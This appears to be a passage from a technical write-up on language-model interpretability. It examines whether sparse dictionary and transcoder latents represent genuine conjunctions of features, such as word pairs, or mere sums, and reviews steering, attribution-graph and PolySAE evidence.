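The candidates were concepts such as wealth and gender, so the experiment doesn't test conjunctions, but it does show how well a plain sum can steer a model. When the researchers added the directions for "poor" and "female" together, Gemma 2 9B wrote about a homeless woman. A composite latent could also steer text towards a combination without any conjunctive component c.

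The exponent might still help to identify composites. A composite latent's direction is an equal mixture of a and b, so later layers should respond to it less readily than to a or b alone. If a and b together give p = 2.3, the equal mixtures a + b and a − b should together give about 1.8. A genuine c paired with an unrelated feature should give more than 2. This prediction is inferred from the fitted curve and assumes that later layers are equally sensitive to a and b.

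### Word pairs and words in context

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to compound words, which shows that one can read a word pair from a few neurons. The finding makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that the layer's learned weights compute the pair. The finding isn't evidence that the model uses the pair, because a neuron can respond to a pair without affecting the model's next-word prediction.

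Bricken and colleagues examined how latents affect the model's output as well as what activates them. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. The latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the scores of words such as "denominator" and "theorem", and a more specific one for machine learning raised "dataset" and "classifier". The researchers also set latents to zero, or held them at a high value while the model wrote, and the resulting text matched their descriptions of the latents. They took this as evidence that the model uses the features.

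A composite latent could pass all these tests, because each test changes the whole latent. Suppose the model has one feature for "the", which adds 2 to the score of every noun, and another for mathematics, which adds 2 to the score of every mathematical word. The scores have no interaction term, but they become probabilities through an exponential, so the two effects multiply. If the model chooses among four words, one for each combination of the two properties, a mathematical noun such as "denominator" gets a probability of 78%, each word with only one property gets about 10%, and the word with neither gets 1%.

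Bricken and colleagues' model has only one layer, which allows a sharper test. Apart from a final rescaling, its output is a linear function of the feedforward activations, so one could convert c itself into a score for every word. If those scores are negligible, the model doesn't use the conjunction. The published evidence shows that a latent with a ReLU encoder can detect "the" in mathematics and that its whole direction affects the output. It doesn't show that a separate conjunctive feature is genuine in any of the three senses.

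### Transcoder latents and attribution graphs

As an earlier section described, the transcoder latents that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested on 1,500 word pairs detect pairs more specifically than single neurons in ordinary models do. In a newer model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, single neurons passed the same check for 20.1% of the pairs. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons than an ordinary one and activates only some of them for each token. With enough neurons, a model may be able to give common pairs their own neurons and so need less superposition.

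Other experiments in the same paper suggest that the pair latents might not matter to the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced feedforward layers with either transcoders or the layers' own most active neurons followed by a trained linear map. The neurons reproduced each layer's output less accurately than the transcoders did, but they kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what transcoders capture therefore has little effect on behaviour, and the word-pair latents could be part of it. The evidence shows only that these pairs are "genuine" in the first sense, that one can read the pair from the activations. Because the transcoder's encoder is nonlinear, reading the pair this way does not establish that the activations contain an interaction term.

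An attribution graph traces how much each latent contributes to later latents and to the output on one prompt, but a strong link does not show that the model uses everything the latent stores. With transcoders, a direct link is proportional to the dot product between one latent's output direction and a later latent's encoder. A link from a latent that stores a + b + c combines three contributions, and the graph shows only their sum. If the later encoder reads a + b, the link is strong even though c contributes nothing to it.

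A researcher who has measured a, b and c could split each link into these parts without rerunning the model. The result would describe the transcoders rather than the original layers, so the researcher would still need to confirm it by removing c from the model itself.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that near copies of single neurons made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers in these graphs, for every transcoder but one. A conjunction spread over many neurons would be among the other nodes, which are less stable.

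### A dictionary with separate interaction terms

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, built a dictionary that can represent an interaction separately. It keeps the usual encoder but adds products of latents to the decoder. With latent strengths zᵢ, the pairwise version is

h ≈ b₀ + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼqᵢⱼ,

where the vector qᵢⱼ plays the part of c for latents i and j. The full version also includes products of three latents. The dictionary can then describe "Starbucks" as "star" plus "coffee" plus an interaction, instead of giving it a latent of its own.

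Koromilas and colleagues trained these dictionaries on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B. The strength of the learned interactions had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the latents occurred together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance between latents in an ordinary SAE. The interaction terms are therefore unlikely to reflect only how often pairs occur.

But interactions can have other causes, such as saturation, normalisation or competition between latents in the encoder. The new dictionaries also had about the same reconstruction error as ordinary SAEs, even though they can represent everything an ordinary SAE can and have interaction terms as well. These terms therefore seem to have explained little that the sums had missed. To keep the number of parameters low, PolySAE typically builds the interaction vectors of all pairs from 64 shared directions, so it cannot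 give thousands of conjunctions independent directions.

Koromilas and colleagues also report that adding an interaction direction steers the model's output towards the combined meaning. Of these results, this comes closest to the test of adding c, and it supports the claim that later layers can respond to such a direction. It doesn't show that later layers depend on the direction on ordinary text, or that the model's learned weights produce it there. One could test for dependence by removing qᵢⱼ from activations in which both latents are active and leaving the rest unchanged. The size of the addition also matters, since a model may respond to a large one but not to one of natural size.

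None of these studies has applied all the tests to one conjunction. Such a study would measure c, compare it with untrained weights and arbitrary pairs, show that a layer creates it from additive input, and then remove it without disturbing a and b. Word pairs would be a practical place to start because replacing either word gives the four inputs needed to estimate c, and Shabalin and Piotrowski have already found specific latents for more than a thousand pairs.
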